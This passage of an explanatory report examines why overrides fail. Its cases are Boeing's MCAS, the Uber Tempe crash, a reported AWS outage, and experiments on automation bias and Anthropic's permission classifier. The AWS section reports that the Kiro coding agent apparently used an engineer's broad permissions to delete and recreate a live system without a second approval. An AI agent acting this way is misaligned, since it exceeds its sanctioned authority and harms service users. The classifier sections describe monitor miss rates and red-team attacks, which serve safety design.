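Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and FAA regulations and guidance supported them. Boeing also assumed a response time for the pilots. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. In four seconds at 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabilizer by about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome without difficulty. Pilots who reacted in that time would have stopped MCAS less than halfway through its first full command.

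The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. The panel cites a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event.

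Boeing also checked the aircraft's handling when it was 0.6 degrees out of trim. The panel traces that value to three seconds of stabilizer movement at 0.2 degrees a second. MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than this rate, and one full command could move it four times as far.

Boeing's simulator tests also omitted the sensor failure that might cause MCAS to move the stabilizer. The engineers reproduced only the movement and observed how pilots responded. The pilots noticed a turning trim wheel, a heavier column and a falling nose, with no other alarms to deal with.

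### What the crews faced

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference reached 59 degrees. The same false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. This was a common-cause failure, because one bad sensor both caused the wrong command and made it harder for the pilots to diagnose.

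The pilots also knew little about MCAS. The draft operating manual had described it, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing removed the description in early 2016, at about the time that MCAS gained its low-speed authority. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display, although the FAA notes that Boeing had intended the alert to be standard.

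According to the NTSB's account of the flight recorder data, the first nose-down command on the Lion Air flight lasted 10 seconds. The crew trimmed back, and about five seconds later the next command began. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted them, MCAS issued more than 20 further commands in six minutes. The crew countered each one, but only partly countered the last few. If every correction counts as a block, the crew had a high block rate almost to the end, and the aircraft still crashed. MCAS could repeat its command indefinitely, so the crew had to counter it fully every time.

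On the Ethiopian flight, the first MCAS command lasted nine seconds. The captain began to trim about 12 seconds after the stabilizer started to move, three times the assumed delay. He reversed only part of the first command and all of the second, so the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew disconnected the motor. They then had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder captured two brief trim inputs from the pilots, which suggests that they had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

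A third crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft on the flight before the Lion Air accident. The pilots countered several commands before they noticed the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain disconnected the motor, reconnected it, and disconnected it again when the problem returned. The crew flew on to their destination, trimming by hand.

### Why the reviews missed it

The Joint Authorities Technical Review traces the failure to several gaps that let each document look complete. Most basically, nobody assessed MCAS as a whole function, from its sensor to its effect on the aircraft and crew. Descriptions of it were spread across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The panel believes that FAA specialists with the full details would probably have asked for a separate analysis, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, to change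 how the column felt. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

The certification rules made this gap more likely. For a new version of an existing aircraft, they directed attention to each change and the parts it affected. MCAS was a change that depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but it did not affect them, and they were the same as before. The panel recommends that reviewers also examine whatever can affect a change.

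Another gap came from the common shortcut of analysing only the worst case. Boeing had studied what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely while the other gave false readings. It had already classed this double failure as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But false readings from one sensor were enough to lead to the accidents. A single failure is much more likely than a double one, and MCAS had made it far more dangerous.

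Boeing also analysed repeated false activations. It concluded that several were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully restore the trim after each. As a result, the formal analysis did not lead Boeing to add a cumulative limit.

The panel found no complete assessment of the crew's workload when a faulty sensor set off all its associated alarms. Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to such a fault, and MCAS had made those assumptions invalid. Because the analysis relied on the pilots as the main protection, it did not lead the engineers to add sensor voting or limits on MCAS's authority.

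The probability calculation was also generous. Boeing had to show that one MCAS failure, which it rated "hazardous", had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, so the system could meet the target with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The panel considers that the 1 in 1,000 figure in the guidance was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

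The FAA was in a poor position to catch any of this. It first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to a Boeing unit that certified work on the agency's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did this work.

### Boeing's position, and the role of crews and maintenance

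Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. The panel says the two versions differed in important ways. In 2019, Boeing told the NTSB that it had rated the hazard as it did because pilots would readily notice the movement, could return the aircraft to level flight with the column or the trim, and would recognise continuous nose-down trimming as a runaway stabilizer, for which they had a procedure. But the false commands were not continuous. On each accident flight, the first lasted 9 or 10 seconds, and the next began about five seconds after the pilots finished trimming.

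Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, treats this as evidence against the regulations, since two planes of a compliant model had crashed within five months. It blames the crashes on flawed design, faulty assumptions about pilots, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA.

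Other explanations put more weight on the crews. The surviving Lion Air crew had no warning about MCAS, and after the Lion Air accident the FAA concluded that an average crew could diagnose and handle the problem using existing procedures. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure, which told crews to disconnect the trim motor and leave it disconnected. The Ethiopian crew disconnected it but apparently reconnected it later.

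Maintenance also contributed. The Indonesian investigators found that an earlier repair had left the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor miscalibrated, and that the repairers had not noticed. A correct installation test would have exposed the fault, but the investigators could not establish whether mechanics had done one.

These facts help to explain why these particular aircraft crashed, but they do not make the safety case sound. Sensors sometimes fail, and a design that relies on pilots has to work with the pilots that airlines employ. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights did not match Boeing's assumptions, so the safe landing of one flight gives little support to those assumptions.

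### The redesign as a list of limits

After the second accident, regulators grounded the aircraft. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, a safe flight must no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing rewrote the software, and the FAA and Boeing evaluated it in simulators and in flight before the aircraft returned to service. The new limits were these:

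1. **Two sensors.** The flight computers compare both angle-of-attack readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. The differences on the accident flights were several times larger than this. The computers cannot tell which sensor is wrong, but they do not need to, because the crew can fly without MCAS.
2. **One activation per event.** Releasing the trim switch no longer resets MCAS. The reading must first fall well below the threshold and then rise above it again. If a pilot trims during an activation, MCAS pauses and may resume, but its total movement cannot exceed one command.
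3. **A cumulative limit.** The software compares the stabilizer's position with where it was when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS switches off. Engineers chose the limit so that pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the column alone.
4. **A monitor across computers.** Each of the two flight computers checks the trim commands against its own calculation. If they disagree for a total of one second, the computer that detects the error can block the other's commands and take over.

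The largest single command is still 2.5 degrees. Boeing removed the danger mainly by preventing commands from adding up and by stopping MCAS when its sensors disagree. The signal that engages MCAS still bypasses the column cutout switch, but the software now sends it only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. Boeing could leave the bypass in place because the limit on cumulative commands now protects the pilots' control of the elevator.

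Under the new limits, MCAS continues to operate on one sensor if the electronics detect that the other has failed outright. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because any false activation in that case would stop after one command. The cumulative limit resets its reference position after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. A reviewer would need to check this kind of reset carefully, since a badly chosen reset was part of the original fault.

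The monitor that compares the two computers does not protect against a false sensor reading, because the standby computer switches to the same sensor data as the computer it is checking, and two healthy computers given the same data would agree. Boeing added the monitor to protect against a rare computer fault, uncovered in the wider review, that also required a quick response from the pilots. Neither this monitor nor the sensor comparison can therefore replace the other.

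### How far one investigation can go

Accident investigators can establish in unusual detail how a failure happened. The flight recorders captured each movement of the stabilizer and each crew response, and Boeing's documents recorded the assumptions that those responses contradicted. This is strong evidence that a component can defeat a nominal override through a shared actuator, and that a formal safety process can fail to detect this risk.

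The evidence is weaker on what would have prevented the accidents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but this can't be tested. The panel and the NTSB also worked from preliminary accident reports, and the FAA was reviewing an aircraft it had certified.

This kind of investigation also cannot show how often crews would stop a false MCAS command, because investigators chose the two crashes and one safe landing for what went wrong. The NTSB was concerned that manufacturers had made similar assumptions about pilots in other aircraft, but it did not count how many had. Estimating how reliably people stop wrong commands also requires records of successful corrections, which may never reach an accident investigator.

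## Incident reports: disabled overrides and inherited permissions

MCAS defeated overrides that were switched on and working. An override can also be missing when it is needed, because someone has turned it off in a particular operating mode or because its rules do not cover the component that is acting. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while its factory-fitted emergency braking was off. At Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), an AI coding agent reportedly caused an outage in December 2025 by using an engineer's permissions to make a change without the second approval normally needed.

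The evidence for the crash is much stronger than the evidence for the outage. Federal investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Most public details of the outage come from unnamed employees who spoke to a newspaper, and from Amazon, which disputes their account.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving software and was testing the car on a fixed route. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the final accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

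| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
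| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; detected an emergency and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Ended the wait, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
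| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator took the steering wheel |

The car lost a little speed towards the end only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The software tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact, as she walked across the road towards the car's path, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

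Uber's engineers had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained operators for this with motorised dummies. Because the software could not anticipate this hazard, the car's safety depended on the operators paying attention.

### A one-second wait before braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a rate of change in deceleration (*jerk*) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it did not brake for one second, a delay called *action suppression*. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

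Uber told investigators that software still in development may detect hazards that do not exist, and that it did not want the car to make extreme manoeuvres in response. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable.

If the hazard remained after one second, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within the two limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

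Together, these rules meant that the software would never brake hard unless the obstacle moved away or the software found a route around it. An emergency began, by definition, only when braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, and after another second the car in Tempe was about 19 metres closer. In Simplex terms, the emergency response took over only after the car had left the recoverable region.

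Besides the delay, the software had a jerk limit, which restricted how quickly braking could increase. Under that limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, if the software had started braking at once but kept to its limits, the car would have hit the woman at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 24 miles per hour.

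### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

Volvo had built the car with a system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. The system could detect pedestrians and cyclists and avoid or soften a collision with them at up to 43 miles per hour. It was active when a person drove the car and switched off automatically when Uber's software took over.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between commands if both systems sent one. The companies avoided this gap in the car's arbitration logic by removing one of the two sources of commands.

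After the crash, Volvo simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the time of the original impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before it. It avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top of the system's speed range. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also re-created the crash on a closed course, with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

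### The operator as the last safeguard

The operator had a television programme streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for five of the last six seconds.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then moved the logging to a tablet on the dashboard and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The tablet made logging simpler, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to do it.

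The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. On this view, the car had a working override that the operator failed to use.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent (the next section covers experiments on this). Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 still found 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so Uber had evidence that its main safeguard, the operator's attention, was sometimes absent.

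### How the driving software gained authority

The car followed its planned path unless someone or something intervened. Volvo's system could have intervened whether or not Uber's software had recognised the pedestrian. With Volvo's system off, the car would brake for her automatically only if Uber's software predicted a collision. Even after it predicted one, the car stayed on its existing course during the one-second wait. The operator got no alert and no longer had a colleague in the next seat, so had to notice the danger unaided.

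Uber had a practical reason for each choice, and no single choice gave the software authority over whether to brake for a pedestrian. But together, the choices meant that a wrong prediction was enough to cause a collision if the operator was not watching.

Uber later solved the technical problems by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on which braking command should have priority, so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also removed the one-second wait, allowed the software to brake even when it could only soften a collision, and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but this is only weak evidence that the original worry was unfounded, because it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour.

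### An outage at Amazon Web Services

Kiro is Amazon's AI coding agent, which can make a series of changes on a user's behalf. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption.

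The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. The engineer had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. (An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

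Amazon's argument is strong, because anyone using that role could have caused the same damage by hand or with an ordinary script. The role needed fixing whichever tool the engineer had chosen. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. Amazon said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It also described the event as very small. The event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had contacted Amazon about it.

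| Claim | Who makes it | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| A cost-management service failed in December 2025 | The newspaper's unnamed sources | Confirms it |
| An AI tool was involved | The newspaper's unnamed sources | Confirms it, but calls it a coincidence |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | The newspaper's unnamed sources | Gives no duration in its rebuttal |
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | The newspaper's unnamed sources | Does not address it in its rebuttal |
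| The engineer did not need a second approval | The Financial Times | Says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems |
| AI tools played a part in a second AWS outage | Unnamed Amazon employees | Denies it |

On the last of these claims, a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS.

### How both accounts can be true

If both accounts are accurate, the outage required a role that permitted the deletion, as Amazon says, and an agent that chose to carry it out, as the newspaper's sources say. A correctly configured role would have blocked the command no matter who sent it. An engineer working by hand with the same faulty role might have chosen a less drastic repair, though nobody can verify this, and engineers sometimes delete the wrong thing too.

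AWS's advice to customers supports both accounts. In guidance on its security blog that mentions Kiro, AWS warns that developers often let an agent use their own administrator credentials. Organisations give developers broad permissions because they trust them to judge what to delete and when. An agent that inherits those permissions can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgement. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, whatever its intended task.

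Amazon is therefore right that any tool could have caused this damage, but that does not make every tool equally likely to cause it. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote a command to delete it, whereas an agent chooses its commands as it runs. Amazon's rebuttal includes no error rates for similar changes made with and without agents, which it would need to show that agents make no more mistakes than people do. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use for Kiro. As more engineers work through an agent, it becomes more likely that one of them will give it a role with too many permissions.

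The two explanations lead to different designs. If the role was the whole problem, AWS needs to narrow it and have a second person review changes to live systems, whichever tool the engineer uses. If the agent's choice also mattered, the agent needs narrower permissions than the engineer it works for.

AWS now lets customers do this with permission rules that can target requests made through AWS-run servers based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. In one AWS example, the rule lets an agent read stored files but not delete them, while the developer may still have permission to delete them directly. However, an agent that can use the developer's command line can bypass those servers, and then the rule does not apply. A security team can close this gap by creating a separate role for agents and setting a ceiling on its permissions. The agent can then do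 only what both the role and the ceiling allow, however it sends its commands.

It is also unclear whether Kiro's own approval gate was on. Users can configure which actions Kiro may take, and Amazon did not disclose in its rebuttal whether the engineer had kept the default setting or had approved the deletion. An unnamed senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that the gate was off. If the engineer did approve the deletion, the gate was on but failed to stop a bad proposal. Keeping the default setting would help only if the gate had been off, while a second reviewer who examined the change could help in either case.

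### Questions to ask about an override

These cases suggest three questions about any override, which reviewers can put to a design before anyone builds it.

*In which modes is the safeguard off?* The share of time a safeguard is active can be misleading. Volvo's emergency braking may have been on for much of the car's life, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving, so it offered no protection against that software's mistakes.

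The same could happen at the invented reactor. Suppose operators bypass the high-temperature trip during start-up, which accounts for 2 per cent of operating hours. If the AI tool's bad recommendations were spread evenly over operating hours, 1 in 50 would come while the trip was off. But the tool may have learned mostly from steady operation and make more mistakes during start-up. The trip could then be off for a much larger share of the bad recommendations, such as 1 in 4.

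Safeguards differ in who can switch them off. In Tempe, the operator disabled Volvo's braking by turning on Uber's software, without making a separate decision to do so. Kiro's users can choose which actions need their approval, so an engineer in a hurry can remove the approval step meant to slow them down. A permission limit set by a security team is harder to remove because the engineer cannot change it alone.

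*Whose permissions does the component use?* If the reactor's advisory tool ran under an engineer's account, it might be able to change the trip's settings and so disable its own safeguard, even if nobody meant to give it that ability.

Narrower permissions do not remove the authority a component gains through its advice. In March 2026 Amazon described a separate set of outages on its retail website and app, one of which involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have, but even on this account the tool's advice contributed to the outage. Fortune reports that internal documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and credits CNBC with finding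 that the reference was deleted before a staff meeting to discuss the outages.

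## Experiments: how often people stop a wrong machine output

An approval gate such as Kiro's stops a bad change only if the person refuses it. Accident and incident reports rarely record such refusals, so experimenters show people outputs known to be wrong and count how many they stop. The *block rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a safeguard stops.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it adequately. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into *commission errors*, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and *omission errors*, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them.

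At the invented reactor, an operator makes a commission error by accepting a cut in cooling while a gauge shows the vessel heating up, and an omission error by overlooking a failing pump because the tool raised no alert. An approval gate can guard only against commission errors, since it gives the operator only the tool's proposals to review.

Aviation researchers described the problem first, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Automation*, an early NASA report, recounts how the aviation industry and US agencies had pushed to automate cockpits to reduce human error. The automated aids were usually right. In simulator studies in the 1990s, researchers gave pilots false alerts, such as an engine-fire warning that the other instruments contradicted, and many pilots shut down a healthy engine.

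Dratsch and colleagues applied a similar method to radiology in 2023. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

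### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

A much larger experiment tested approval gates directly. Claude Code, an AI coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode an automated classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, so the user sees far fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with this experiment, which compared the classifier with people.

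For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

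The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
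| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise, a mild form of the common-cause failure described earlier. A system that required both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

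The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. But Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

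### How much weight the 13.6 per cent can bear

With this many testers, chance could shift the figure by only about 2 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as engineers would at work.

The participants had no code of their own to lose and did not know the environment well, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on a live system, and less knowledge to draw on. They were also being paid to complete a task that the prompts interrupted. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. On balance, engineers guarding their own work would probably block more than 13.6 per cent, but the experiment can't show how much more.

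Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in a product announcement. Anthropic does not say how it chose the dangerous commands or how many different ones it used. If they resembled the cases its engineers had in mind when they built the classifier, the figure of 89 per cent would be too high. However, the testers would have had to block more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, so the finding that the classifier did better is more reliable than either percentage.

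Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment. That rate matters because any safeguard can block 100 per cent of dangerous commands by refusing everything. Anthropic says the classifier blocks something in about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a customer, but does not say how many of those blocks were justified.

The earlier estimate for the invented reactor assumed that the operator and the trip each fail independently 1 time in 100, so both fail once in 10,000 bad changes. If the operator failed as often as these testers, and the trip still failed independently 1 time in 100, both would fail about once in 116 bad changes. The operator would also accept six bad cuts in a row about 42 per cent of the time, or about 74 per cent at the 5 per cent block rate seen late in the sessions.

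### Giving the approval to a classifier

A classifier that approves commands in place of a person is itself an AI component, so a reviewer has to ask the same questions about it as about the agent, starting with whether anyone could stop a dangerous command that it lets through.

Nobody has verified this classifier the way engineers verify a Simplex monitor. Its 89 per cent figure comes from one set of commands, and the classifier could do much worse on others.

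Anthropic had the AI safety company Apollo Research look for such cases by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail, so 7 per cent is not an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use. The improvement suggests that the information available to a classifier limits how well it can judge a command, as it does for a human operator.

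Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user therefore regains control just after the agent has repeatedly attempted actions that the classifier flagged as risky. A user who has seen few prompts that day may be more alert than the testers were, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

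### Physicians and nurses with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

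Other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Participants put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the flawed set.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those three as the control group, they correctly diagnosed roughly 60 per cent of the cases with wrong advice. That is far better than the testers' 13.6 per cent, but about 30 points below what physicians achieved with good advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

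In a larger study, Morey, Rayo and Woods of Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate how worried they were about each patient (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Participants worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

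The researchers measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate predictions and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. A drop of 100 per cent means that they could no longer tell the two kinds of patient apart, and a larger drop means that they worried more about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies.

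The algorithm did badly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy. Its misleading predictions caused the participants to get these cases wrong too. A reviewer who tested the nurses and the algorithm separately would have missed this, and might have expected each to make up for the other's weaknesses.

The study is limited evidence about working nurses, because nearly all the participants were students and none had a real patient to check. The researchers had also developed the testing method that the results support. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) notes, however, that they adjusted for clinical experience. The American Nurses Foundation, not an AI company, paid for the work.

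### Whether experience helps

Experience seems to offer some protection, although the evidence is mixed. In the 2023 mammography experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than novices but still got more than half of those cases wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, reports that incorrect feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 per cent among students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, which may explain part of the difference.

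*AISIM*, another 2025 imaging study, compared general practitioners with several groups of radiologists. When all three of the AI's top suggestions were wrong, the odds that participants' diagnoses matched the AI's were about 3.8 times higher with the tool than without it. The study found no significant difference by experience, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out that specialist radiologists were far less susceptible than general practitioners, or about twice as susceptible.

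Morey et al. conclude from their own work and other studies that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. A design review therefore should not assume that experienced operators will stop a known share of wrong outputs, even if they do better on average.

### Clinicians who kept their own answer

Not every experiment finds that people follow wrong advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 physicians and surgeons and one nurse practitioner from six US health systems. Twenty-two of the 35 were residents or fellows still in training. Each participant listened to 12 simulated reports on injured children and decided, among other things, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recordings averaged about a minute and a half, and participants had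 until 30 seconds after each one ended to decide.

In six of the cases, a simulated AI system displayed a summary of the patient's data, followed by two recommendations at the end of the recording. Three of the 12 recommendations each participant saw were deliberately wrong. The researchers put these errors in borderline cases so that they would look realistic.

Decisions were more accurate with the summary and recommendations than with no AI support, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues found no detectable difference between decisions made with right and wrong recommendations. A sample of this size could miss a modest effect, so wrong advice may still have done some harm, but there was no collapse like the one in the mammography experiment.

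Timing probably explains much of this. Clinicians often chose an answer while the recording was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. In 31 instances, a clinician had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and the clinician switched to the wrong answer in only two of them. In another 12 instances, the clinician had not yet answered when the wrong recommendation appeared, and half of those answers were wrong. This comparison is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and clinicians who answered late may have found the case harder.

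The same independence made good advice less useful. When a correct recommendation appeared after clinicians had chosen a wrong answer, they switched to the right one in 15 cases and remained wrong in 51. In about a third of all decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared.

One emergency physician said a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop and think, which was useful even if the AI was wrong. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations. When people ignore an advisory system, it has little effective authority but also provides little benefit.

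### What raises the block rate

The trauma experiment supports asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's, although Mastrianni and colleagues did not randomly assign clinicians to do this. According to their summary of other researchers' tests, committing first can make people less likely to accept AI recommendations, whether right or wrong, and users find such systems less useful. People who commit first may therefore stop more wrong outputs partly because they are more reluctant to change their answers.

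Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a wrongful rejection would cause. At the reactor, an operator could enter their own choice of cooling flow before the tool displays its recommendation. Wrongly rejecting a cut in cooling then wastes some water, while wrongly rejecting an increase may let the vessel overheat. A designer could therefore require the extra step only for cuts.

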